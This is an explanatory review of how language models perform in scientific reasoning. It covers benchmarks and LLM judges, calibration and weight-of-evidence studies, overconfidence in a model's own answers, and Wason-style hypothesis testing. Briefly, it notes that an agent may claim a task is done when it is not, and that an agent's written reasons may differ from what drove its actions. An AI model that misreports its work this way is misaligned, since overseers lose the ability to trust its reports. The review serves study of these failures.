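# Overconfidence, failures of multi-step inference and plateaus in scientific discovery by language models

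## How language models are used in science and how they are tested

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, write code and work through problems step by step. Examples from 2025 include OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Since about 2023, researchers have used such models to propose hypotheses, run experiments, analyse data and write papers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports that publications on these systems made up about 1% of all AI papers in chemistry and materials science through 2024 and nearly 5% in the first months of 2026.

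Some discoveries made with language models have survived outside checks. But studies from 2025 and 2026 also find models that overstate their confidence, keep conclusions after evidence counts against them, fail at long chains of inference, and in some settings stop improving when given more computation.

Attempts to automate scientific reasoning are older than language models. DENDRAL, a program that Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed in 1965, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which are measurements of the masses of a molecule's fragments. It used explicit rules that a chemist could read to generate candidate structures, compare each with the spectrum and reject those that did not fit. A language model's behaviour comes from statistical regularities in its training text rather than from rules like these, so researchers have to test it to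 find out how well it reasons.

### The cycle of inquiry

Empirical research runs in a loop. A scientist asks a question, proposes a hypothesis (an answer that could turn out to be wrong), runs an experiment whose result should depend on whether the hypothesis is true, interprets the result, and keeps, changes or drops the hypothesis.

A chemistry student wants to know which metal is in a white powder. The student dissolves the powder in water and adds dilute hydrochloric acid, and a white solid settles out. Among the common metal ions, only silver, lead and mercury(I) do this. The student guesses silver and adds ammonia, which would dissolve silver chloride, turn the mercury compound black and leave lead chloride unchanged. The solid doesn't change, so silver is ruled out and lead is the most likely metal. Lead forms a bright yellow solid with potassium chromate, and one appears when the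 student adds potassium chromate to a fresh portion of the solution.

The ammonia test was a good experiment because each of the three candidates would have produced a different result. Adding more acid would have used up powder, and the student would have learned nothing. The student then took the step that everything else depends on, giving up on silver when the result counted against it.

A language model can take over any or all stages of this loop. It can read the literature and suggest a question or hypothesis, write simulation code or send commands to an instrument, analyse the results, and write the report. Machine learning was a natural field to start with because its research follows a fairly standard path and is done on a computer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) breaks a typical machine learning study into seven steps, from generating ideas to producing the report, and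 cites AI Scientist, a 2024 system that goes from the idea to a finished paper and then reviews it. Other fields have followed, and the examples in *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) include CMBAgent, which measures cosmological parameters from supernova data without human involvement, and EarthLink, which plans and carries out analyses in climate science.

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call any system "autonomous" if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research. The definition covers both programs that only search for ideas and programs that run a whole project.

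### Models, agents and traces

A language model on its own only turns text into text, so it cannot carry out an experiment. To let it act, engineers run it in a loop where it uses tools, receives the results and selects its next action. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. The software around the model, which includes the prompts, the tools and the rules of the loop, is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness.

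In the white powder example, the scaffold first sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools such as "add reagent" or "run flame test", and the format for the final answer. The model replies with a request to add hydrochloric acid. The software carries out the request, in a real or simulated laboratory, and returns the observation that a white precipitate formed. The scaffold adds this to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which makes its next request. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps.

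A trace is the full record of a run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. It is the nearest thing to a laboratory notebook, and most of what researchers know about how agents go wrong comes from reading traces. But Ding and colleagues warn that the reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones it acted on. Outsiders also often lack access to traces. Of the 24 working research systems whose papers Ding and colleagues reviewed, 20 had public code, but only 9 came with traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

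### Benchmarks, answer keys and judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that different models face the same test. Under the simplest rule, a program compares the model's answers with a list of correct ones, called an answer key. Multiple-choice answers must match the key exactly, but the key usually allows some tolerance for measured quantities. For instance, one simulation task from Ríos-García and colleagues is to find how fast atoms diffuse in molten silica, and any value within 20% of the key's counts as correct.

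For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,125 questions. They used templates to turn entries from open scientific databases into questions, computed some answers with chemistry software, and asked experts to write other questions. A panel then had to agree that each question was valid, so the benchmark was prepared with more care than usual. Song and colleagues point out that some widely used science benchmarks have wrong answers in their answer keys, which means that a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

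Most tests score only the outcome, comparing the agent's final answer with the reference regardless of how the agent reached it. The advantage is that an agent gets no credit for merely claiming success. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The drawback is that an agent that correctly guessed "lead" after the first white precipitate would get the same mark as the student who did the work.

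Essays, research plans and whole papers have no answer key. Human experts can grade them, but this is slow and costs money, so many tests instead use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output, often against a written list of criteria. In the studies that Ding and colleagues review, a strong judge agrees with human preferences about 80% of the time. In the same studies, judges give higher scores to longer answers and to text they identify as their own, and their scores are affected by the order in which they read the answers. Matching human preferences between two answers is also much easier than spotting a flawed experiment. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when used as the evaluator.

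### Kinds of test

In question-and-answer tests, a model gives a single answer to each question, typically one like "Which of these oxides is white and insoluble in water?" Well-known examples are GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam. These tests are easy to run and score, and a model can do well on them with broad factual knowledge. It is doubtful that this success carries over to research, since GPT-5 scored 86% on the GPQA-Diamond set but only 60% to 75%, depending on the field, on questions that Song and colleagues drew from actual research projects.

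In a data-analysis test, the agent gets a dataset and has to work out what it shows, usually by writing and running code. ScienceAgentBench uses tasks from published studies, and BixBench uses tasks from computational biology. The agent has to make real analytical choices, but it cannot collect another measurement when the data are ambiguous, so these tests cover the interpretation stage of the cycle and leave out most of the experimental stage.

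Simulated worlds restore that stage. The agent chooses which experiments to run, and a program computes the results. Ríos-García and colleagues built one in which the agent faces almost exactly the student's problem. It receives an unknown solution and 14 tools, with which it can add reagents, heat the sample, spin it in a centrifuge, measure its acidity, hold it in a flame and look at colours. The program calculates each result from thermodynamic data instead of reading it from a script. The easy version has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike. The sample is limited, so wasted tests leave less for useful ones. At the end the agent submits a list of ions and scores 1 if the list is right and 0 if it is not. Researchers can repeat such a run thousands of times and always know the right answer, because they chose what went into the solution.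 However, the world contains only what its designers thought to include, so the agent doesn't face problems such as a mislabelled bottle.

Open-ended research tasks are the tests most like actual research. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate a published machine-learning paper, and the attempt is graded against criteria developed with the paper's authors. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on research-engineering problems, with the same amount of time for both. In even more open-ended tasks, an agent writes a new paper on a question nobody has answered. There can be no answer key for such a paper, so an LLM, human reviewers, or someone who repeats the experiment must judge it.

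### Proofs and experiments

Mathematics avoids much of this trouble. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every line follows from what came before. If the proof passes, the theorem is true. A confident tone or good writing style does not affect the result. Failed attempts use computing time but do no other harm, because only correct proofs pass. Computer-checked proofs are therefore among the most reliable results that language models have produced. However, the program cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

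There is no such program for the white powder. The first white solid was consistent with three metals. Lead chloride is also fairly soluble, so a weak lead solution might have produced no solid, and a hasty student would have ruled out lead. In a flame test, a trace of sodium from somebody's fingers can produce enough yellow light to hide every other colour. Even after the chromate test, the powder might contain a second metal that nobody has tested for. More tests reduce the number of explanations that fit, but they never establish a single one with the certainty of a proof.

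Ding and colleagues rank the available checks on eight levels, according to whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is to pass without being right. Proof checkers come first, followed by tests that run code, then by physical instruments and simulators. Human experts come sixth, because a well-written argument can mislead them, and a model's opinion of its own work comes last. Even checks on the third level can be wrong. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

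A language model can complete a task without establishing a fact. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes a task that passes a scripted check from a scientific claim, which needs independent support. This distinction matters more with agents because, as *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues, they make it easy to produce plausible accounts with supporting statistics, and such accounts can be wrong.

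Which success rate matters also depends on whether correct answers can be recognized. A model's output varies from run to run, so testers often repeat a task and report either Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or Pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent identifies the powder correctly in 70% of independent attempts, its Pass@5 is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%, while its Pass^5 is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Pass@5 is the more useful measure when a proof checker can pick out a correct attempt. A chemist who cannot tell correct runs from incorrect ones has more reason to care about Pass^5.

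### Four failures, and which models have them

Confidence is misjudged when the probability a model assigns to its claims differs from how often such claims are true, as when an agent is 99% sure that a sample contains lead after the first white precipitate. Overinterpretation means drawing a stronger or more general conclusion than the data support, such as concluding that every jar on the shelf contains lead because one did. A chain of inference breaks when a mistake or a forgotten result at one step spoils the conclusions that depend on it, as when an agent notes that ammonia did not dissolve the solid but continues as if the metal were silver. A plateau is a range over which increasing an input, such as model size, reasoning time or the number of samples or agents, brings little or no gain.

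These properties vary from one language model to another. Ríos-García and colleagues gave three models the same 20 factual questions about identifying inorganic salts. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o got 25% right, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B got 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, got 70%. Each question is worth five percentage points, so the gap between the two better models means little, but the gap between them and GPT-4o is hard to attribute to chance. A study of GPT-4o alone would have suggested that language models know little about salts, and that conclusion would have been out of date within about a year.

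Publication also takes time. That comparison appeared in April 2026, when its oldest model was 20 months old. A model's name doesn't fully identify what was tested, because companies change the services through which researchers use their models, a problem Song and colleagues raise about their own results. This report therefore lists the models tested and the date for every experiment below. When a failure has been shown only in older models, it is unknown whether newer ones share it until someone repeats the test.

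## Stated confidence and the weight models give to evidence

A laboratory with a hundred candidate hypotheses and money for ten experiments needs to know which of a model's predictions to trust. A model that is right only a quarter of the time can still help if its stated confidence is high mainly when it is right. If its confidence is the same either way, the laboratory has to run the experiments to find out which predictions were good, so the model saves it very little.

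### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the hypotheses turn out true. About 70% of the hypotheses given a probability of 0.7, for example, should be true. Discrimination is the ability to give true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones. It is often measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

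A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, or discrimination without calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Someone who says 2% before every wet day and 1% before every dry one has perfect discrimination, but their forecasts greatly understate the chance of rain on wet days.

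The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster whose predictions come true 20% of the time but who always claims to be 90% sure scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each correct prediction and 0.9² = 0.81 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. A second forecaster with the same success rate who always claims to be 20% sure averages 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Neither forecaster can tell the correct predictions from the wrong ones, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from calibration.

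If an event happens with frequency q and a forecaster always gives it probability p, the average Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q, so both exaggerating and hedging make the score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

When half of the hypotheses in a test are true, a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Beating that score takes only a little knowledge of the hypotheses and sensible use of the probability scale.

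### Predicting the results of experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested how well 15 language models could predict the results of 405 real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts took the experiments from papers that first appeared after March 31, 2025, and described each set-up and the measurements but left out the result. One question describes a light-absorbing bismuth vanadate electrode and asks how many seconds the fast part of its current response takes when the light comes on (the answer is about 0.002). Around 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 28% ask for a number and 32% for an answer in words. The models had no web search, so they could not look up the papers.

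The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with 25%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 23% and GPT-5.2 with 21%. A separate panel of human experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, scored 20%. Accuracy depended heavily on the question format, with Gemini 3 Pro getting 36% of multiple-choice questions right but only 13% of numerical ones. Even 36% is not impressive, because the multiple-choice questions had three or four options, and random guessing would score 25% to 33% on those with a single correct answer.

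The models' confidence ratings are a more serious problem than their low accuracy, which is forgivable because people run experiments when the results are hard to predict. Models and experts rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and also rated how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they considered impossible to predict and about 80% of those they considered very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Qwen 3 235B was right 17% of the time, with an average confidence of 4.7, compared with 3.0 for the experts.

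The flat line is better described as a failure of discrimination than as a failure of calibration, the term Sehwag and colleagues use, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability. The models' ratings did not separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Some questions were more predictable than others, and the models' accuracy rose with the experts' feasibility ratings, as the experts' own accuracy did, but the models couldn't pick out the predictable questions themselves.

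The models' ratings did track accuracy to some extent, though. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence averaged 2.2 on numerical questions, where it was right 14% of the time, and 3.8 on multiple-choice questions, where it was right 34% of the time. But it also averaged 3.7 on questions answered in words, where it was right only 18% of the time.

There are several reasons to be careful with the human side of the comparison:

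- The panel was small. The percentages that the researchers give for degrees and fields fit a group of 39 people.
- The matching of experts to questions was loose. The specialities listed for high-energy physics questions include zoology, and those for catalysis include digital technologies in education. The experts got only 9% of the chemistry questions right, against 26% in physics, and poor matching may be part of the reason.
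- One published expert response cites particular figures from two earlier papers, one of them on the same detector. At least some experts therefore seem to have used the literature, which the models could not search.
- The 80% applies to a minority of questions. Experts who are right 20% of the time overall cannot be right 80% of the time on more than about a quarter of the test.

I would therefore not read much into the fact that some models beat the experts on accuracy.

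The difference in the ratings is harder to attribute to bad matching, which lowers the experts' accuracy but doesn't easily produce a rise from 5% to 80%. Bad matching can't explain why the experts' ratings also predicted which questions the models would get right.

Missing knowledge explains only part of the models' poor performance. When the prompt included background facts that experts had selected for each question, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average, and by 1 to 6 points depending on the model, but confidence hardly changed. Every model could already answer more than 70% of direct questions about those facts, yet most did worse when the prompt left out the facts they knew, so they were failing to use knowledge they had. Asking models to write their own background first usually lowered accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 23% to 19% and o3-mini from 20% to 15%, although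 Claude Opus 4.5 gained two points.

### Judging a hypothesis as results come in

The newest models in SciPredict date from late 2025. In July and August 2026, Igoe, Grand and colleagues ran a related test on two later models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, for *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). In their benchmark, EDB-Bio, models give actual probabilities and see the evidence one result at a time.

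EDB-Bio has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for the main test, divided equally between three areas of biology. In the first, each hypothesis is that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells. In the second, it is that a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow. In the third, it is that a genetic variant shifts a human trait, such as a blood measurement, in a given direction. Each hypothesis comes from a real measurement, which the researchers hide from the model. The model sees up to 16 other measurements, some closely related and some irrelevant, and gives the probability that the hidden one supports the hypothesis.

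One hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of a gene called LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model learns that the drug lowered the gene's activity by about 28% in lung cells and raised it by about 45% in skin cells. A different drug had no clear effect on the gene in the stomach cells, and three further results are unrelated. An honest forecaster would stay fairly close to the starting probability. (The hypothesis was true.)

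The researchers made half of the hypotheses in each area true, so always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The table's last column shows the Brier score after a statistical correction described below. Qwen3 is an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and the Ibis0 models are versions of it that the researchers trained on this task.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
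|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.66 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.70 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.73 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.77 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the true one higher about three-quarters of the time. But their Brier scores were worse than they would have gotten by ignoring the evidence and assigning every hypothesis a probability of 0.5, except on genetic variants, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202.

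The main reason is that both models stated probabilities that were too low. One plausible explanation is that they started from the base rates in the raw data, where only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect and only about 10% of the gene and cell-line pairs show a gene that the cells need. Those rates are too low for a test in which half the hypotheses are true. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 5 did well on the catalogue of genetic variants, which mostly records positive findings. But when Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from a probability of 0.5, calibration improved only modestly and the ranking got worse, so a reasonable guess about base rates is unlikely to fully explain the low probabilities.

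The correction in the last column stretches and shifts a model's stated probabilities without changing their order. The researchers fitted its two parameters for each area on half of the hypotheses and applied them to the other half. Claude Opus 5 improved from 0.277 to 0.200, so most of its problem lay in how it used the probability scale, and its judgement of the hypotheses was informative. A laboratory can make the same correction if it has a set of similar hypotheses with known outcomes, which it lacks for a new kind of experiment.

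### Weight of evidence

A final probability depends on the starting belief as well as on the evidence. To study the evidence alone, Igoe and colleagues measured how far each new result moved a model. They used odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The weight of evidence of a result, in decibans, is

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after the result ÷ odds before it).

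Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and three roughly double them. For a forecaster who follows the rules of probability, a result multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A result that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true therefore provides about 4.8 decibans, however likely the forecaster thought the hypothesis was beforehand.

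The researchers next compared the size of each model's updates with what happened. They sorted the updates into five groups by size and, among cases with similar starting beliefs, worked out how much higher or lower the odds of truth were in each group than after updates close to zero. They then fitted a line through the groups. Its slope, β, is 1 if the updates are the right size, below 1 if the model overreacts, and above 1 if it reacts too little.

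Suppose the slope β is 0.5, and a model starting at a probability of 0.5 updates by 10 decibans after seeing a result. Its odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 0.91. With this slope, the result justified an update of only 5 decibans, to odds of about 3.2:1 and a probability of 0.76.

Every model the researchers measured had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for untrained Qwen3 answering immediately. At that slope, when the model updated by 10 decibans, it should have updated by only 1.3, which would move a probability from 0.5 to 0.57 instead of 0.91. The highest was 0.89, for the version of Ibis0 that answers immediately, the only model whose margin of error included 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had slopes between these two.

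The slopes probably exaggerate the problem for models that answer in text. Such a model may return 0.3 the first time it is given a question and 0.4 the second. The researchers drew only one answer at each step, so some of the measured updates are just noise, which pulls the slope towards zero. The Ibis0 classifier always returns the same number for the same input, and its slope was still only 0.41, so noise does not account for all of the overreaction. It is unclear how much of the overreaction noise explains for the two frontier models.

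The models made large updates but learned little from them. After 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved towards the truth by an average of only 1.4 decibans, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.58. On the hypotheses about genes that cancer cells need, neither frontier model had clearly moved closer to the truth. The average update was still in the right direction for all models, up for supporting results and down for contrary ones.

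#### Order, conflict and relevance

The order in which a model sees the same results should not affect the weight it gives them. One test placed a strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten, with the same uninformative results around it. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no detectable effect of position. Claude Opus 5 gave the result 0.3 decibans less weight when it came first. The largest effect was in the Ibis0 classifier, which gave the result 1.0 deciban more weight when it came first, enough to move a probability only from 0.50 to 0.56.

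A second test paired a supporting result with an invented copy that pointed the other way. If the two results are independent evidence, together they should change the log-odds by the sum of their separate effects. GPT-5.6-Sol missed this sum by 0.3 decibans, Claude Opus 5 by 1.6, and untrained Qwen3 answering immediately by 7.5. A biologist who saw two otherwise identical measurements with opposite signs might doubt the assay, so a small departure from the sum is not obviously a mistake, but such doubt would not easily justify a departure of 7.5 decibans.

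The models had more trouble judging relevance. Biologists with doctorates had ranked the kinds of evidence by how directly they bear on the hypothesis. For drug effects, they ranked results for the same drug in other cells first, results for other drugs with the same mechanism second, and summaries of a drug's effect across the whole genome fourth of five. Claude Opus 5 gave those summaries more weight than more specific measurements, and every model gave too little weight to drugs with the same mechanism. On genetic variants, all of the models favoured results about the same variant and a different trait over results about the same gene and the same trait. Even the model that agreed best with the experts had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the area. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that when all the models disagree with the experts in the same direction, the experts'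 ranking could also be wrong.

### What "overconfident" covers

The paper calls the same models underconfident and prone to overreact. These descriptions are compatible because underconfidence concerns the level of a belief and overreaction concerns a change in it. For example, a model might give a hypothesis a probability of 0.15 when half of such hypotheses are true. If it then sees a supporting result worth 3 decibans but updates by 6, it reacts twice as strongly as it should and reaches 0.41. That probability is still too low, since a forecaster who started at 0.5 and gave the result its proper weight would reach 0.67.

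A model is overconfident in a claim when the probability it states for the claim is higher than the frequency with which such claims are true. A model that gives a probability of 0.1 to hypotheses of which half are true is underconfident that they are true and overconfident that they are false, since it is 90% sure of something that is true only half the time. In SciPredict, the claim is that the model's own answer is correct, and a model with an average confidence of 4.7 out of 5 and an accuracy of 17% is overconfident on any sensible reading of the scale.

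Overconfidence is different from overreaction, in which a model changes its probability too much in response to evidence but may end up with one that is too high, too low or about right. It is also different from poor discrimination, because a model can state modest probabilities and still fail to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. An agent that keeps its answer after somebody reverses the evidence for it has another problem, which can't be detected from a single stated probability.

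### Training on a proper scoring rule

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, so a developer can use one as a training signal. Igoe and colleagues did this to train three versions of Ibis0 from Qwen3. Two versions stated a probability p for a hypothesis and received a reward of 1 − (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0. One of these reasons in text before answering, and the other answers immediately. For the third version, a classifier, they replaced the text output with a single number and used a different proper scoring rule.

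All three beat the constant 0.5 in every area. The classifier had the best overall scores, with a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.82. A fairly small open model thus overtook two frontier models on this task. The version that answers immediately gave better-calibrated probabilities than the classifier and sized its updates much better, but it ranked the hypotheses less well. Reasoning before answering had helped the untrained model but made the trained one slightly worse.

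Some test measurements had appeared as evidence in the training data. This leak affected 53% of the test hypotheses on genetic variants, 10% of those on genes that cancer cells need, and under 1% of those on drugs. Removing the affected hypotheses changed the Ibis0 models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so the leak does not explain the gain.

The more important limit is that the improvement transferred only partly to new areas. Further classifiers, each trained on two areas and tested on the third, kept 70% of the full improvement for drug effects, 46% for genes that cancer cells need and 26% for genetic variants. Calibration carried over fairly well, but discrimination, the ability to tell which hypotheses were likely to be true, did not carry over at all. The resulting Brier scores were 0.254, 0.234 and 0.299, so for drug effects and genetic variants the transferred classifiers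 were no better than always saying 0.5.

Even the transfer of calibration may make the method look better than it is. In each of the three areas, half of the hypotheses were true, so a model that learned to centre its probabilities on 0.5 would look well calibrated in all of them. In a laboratory where one hypothesis in ten is true, the same model would be overconfident in the hypotheses.

Better probabilities can also help to choose experiments. The researchers used the classifier to estimate how much each of 16 possible experiments would reduce its uncertainty, and picked the best one. The first experiment chosen this way removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty (a 50:50 question has one bit). Experiments that models picked when simply asked to choose removed at most 0.062 bits, and random ones removed 0.023. But these figures measure the classifier's own uncertainty, which is what the method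 tries to reduce. On a fairer measure, the probability given to the correct conclusion as experiments accumulate, the method did only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5 to choose. When the researchers asked Ibis0 to choose, it did no better than the other models.

Training has also helped models with the related task of comparing research ideas. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models a research goal and two machine-learning ideas, and asked which idea had done better on a published benchmark. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 10,600 such pairs, chose correctly 77% of the time, against 61% for GPT-5. The test did not measure whether the model knows when its choice is doubtful, but the result adds to the case that general-purpose models forecast poorly partly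 because they lack practice with known outcomes.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

In EDB-Bio, models judge hypotheses that come from someone else. A working agent also has to judge conclusions it wrote a few steps earlier, and there is evidence that having written a conclusion is alone enough to change a model's confidence in it.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The two conditions differed only in whether the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The researchers tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in 57 subjects.

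All six models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. Their confidence rose by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage, and 27 points when they chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high". The increase varied a lot between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so in most cases the model had not worked out the answer and might never have chosen it. Its confidence rose because of where the text appeared in the conversation. Three of the four options are always wrong, so raising confidence in all of them mostly raises confidence in wrong answers, and calibration got worse.

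The same researchers compared each model with its base version, which has not had the later training in answering questions, to find the cause of the problem. This training raised accuracy by about 4 points but made calibration much worse, widening the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format widened the gap by almost 3 more. Scoring rules that reward a guess over "I don't know" may also push models toward overconfidence.

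A simple way to partly reduce this overconfidence is to present the model's answer as if the user had proposed it, then ask for a confidence rating. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that this improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. It could matter for agents, because the scaffold normally stores an agent's earlier conclusions as the agent's own messages. But they tested fairly small models on single factual questions, so we don't yet know whether a frontier agent halfway through an investigation trusts its earlier conclusions too much for the same reason.

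## Whether models look for evidence against their own hypotheses

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the evidence that the model saw. An agent running its own investigation also has to choose between experiments that might disprove its hypothesis and ones that will probably support it. Psychologists have studied how people make this choice since 1960, and researchers have recently given language models versions of the same task.

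### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

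The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". One 19-year-old student tried 8 10 12, because she was adding two each time, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. Wason said that each set fitted the rule. She announced that the rule was to start with any number and keep adding two, and Wason told her she was wrong. Every set that goes up in twos also increases, so testing more of them could never have disproved her hypothesis. A set such as 2 4 7 would have shown her that the steps didn't have to be two.

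She announced three more wrong rules, all versions of "the gaps are equal". She then tried 1 4 9, which has unequal gaps. It fitted, and she gave the correct rule after 17 minutes.

Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, and 21 had found it by the end. The six had tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, while those whose first rule was wrong had tried fewer than four. Wason also checked each student's sets against the reasons the student had given. The ratio of incompatible to compatible sets averaged 1.79 for the students who were right the first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong. After Wason rejected a rule, the student's next set still fitted that rule in more than half of the cases.

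### When a test that fits the guess can refute it

Psychologists came to call this behaviour confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the term confuses choosing positive tests with not trying to refute a guess. A positive test examines a case that should have the property if the guess is right, and a negative test examines a case that should not. Trying to refute a guess means picking the test most likely to prove it wrong, which is sometimes a positive test. Which test that is depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, as the table shows for the guess "increasing by two".

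| True rule | The guess is | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | 6 8 10: yes. No positive test can refute the guess | 2 4 7: yes, which refutes it |
| Three even numbers | partly overlapping | 1 3 5: no, which refutes it | 4 6 2: yes, which refutes it |
| Consecutive even numbers | too wide | 1 3 5: no, which refutes it | 2 4 7: no. No negative test can refute the guess |
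| Increasing by two | correct | 6 8 10: yes | 2 4 7: no |

The guess and the true rule can also have no cases in common, and then every positive test refutes the guess. This can't happen in Wason's game if the guess fits 2 4 6, because the true rule does too. Wason deliberately chose a rule that would make people's guesses too narrow.

Researchers usually don't know whether their hypothesis is too narrow or too broad. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests (checking cases the hypothesis picks out) are still more likely to refute a wrong hypothesis than negative tests (checking other cases) when the phenomenon is rare and the hypothesis covers about the same number of cases. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a hypothesis about risk factors also picks out 100 people, 60 of whom have it. A person the hypothesis picks out has a 40% chance of being healthy, which would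 refute the hypothesis. Anyone else has only a 0.4% chance (40 in 9,900) of having the disease, which would also refute it. In general, if the hypothesis and the phenomenon each cover a share p of all cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative test to refute a wrong hypothesis.

So a model that runs mostly positive tests isn't necessarily reasoning badly. That depends on whether its guesses tend to be too narrow.

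### Number games for language models

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (*Failing to Falsify*, April 2026) gave Wason's task to language models in eleven configurations. Three sizes of Qwen3 did the task both with and without writing out their reasoning before each reply. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did it only without written reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did it only with written reasoning.

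The researchers grouped 40 rules into ten sets of four and kept 16 for testing. Each starting triple fits all four rules in its set. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 rounds, the model gives its current guess, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits the rule, but not whether the guess is right. A game counts as solved if any guess was correct, so a model can get credit for a rule it later abandoned.

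Without any special instructions, the models solved between 6% (Qwen3 8B without reasoning) and 73% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the 80 games. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was between 0.14 and 0.72, so every configuration ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Configurations with higher ratios tended to solve more games. These ratios aren't directly comparable with Wason's, because he checked each triple against all the reasons a student had given so far, while Jhaveri and colleagues checked each triple only against the current guess.

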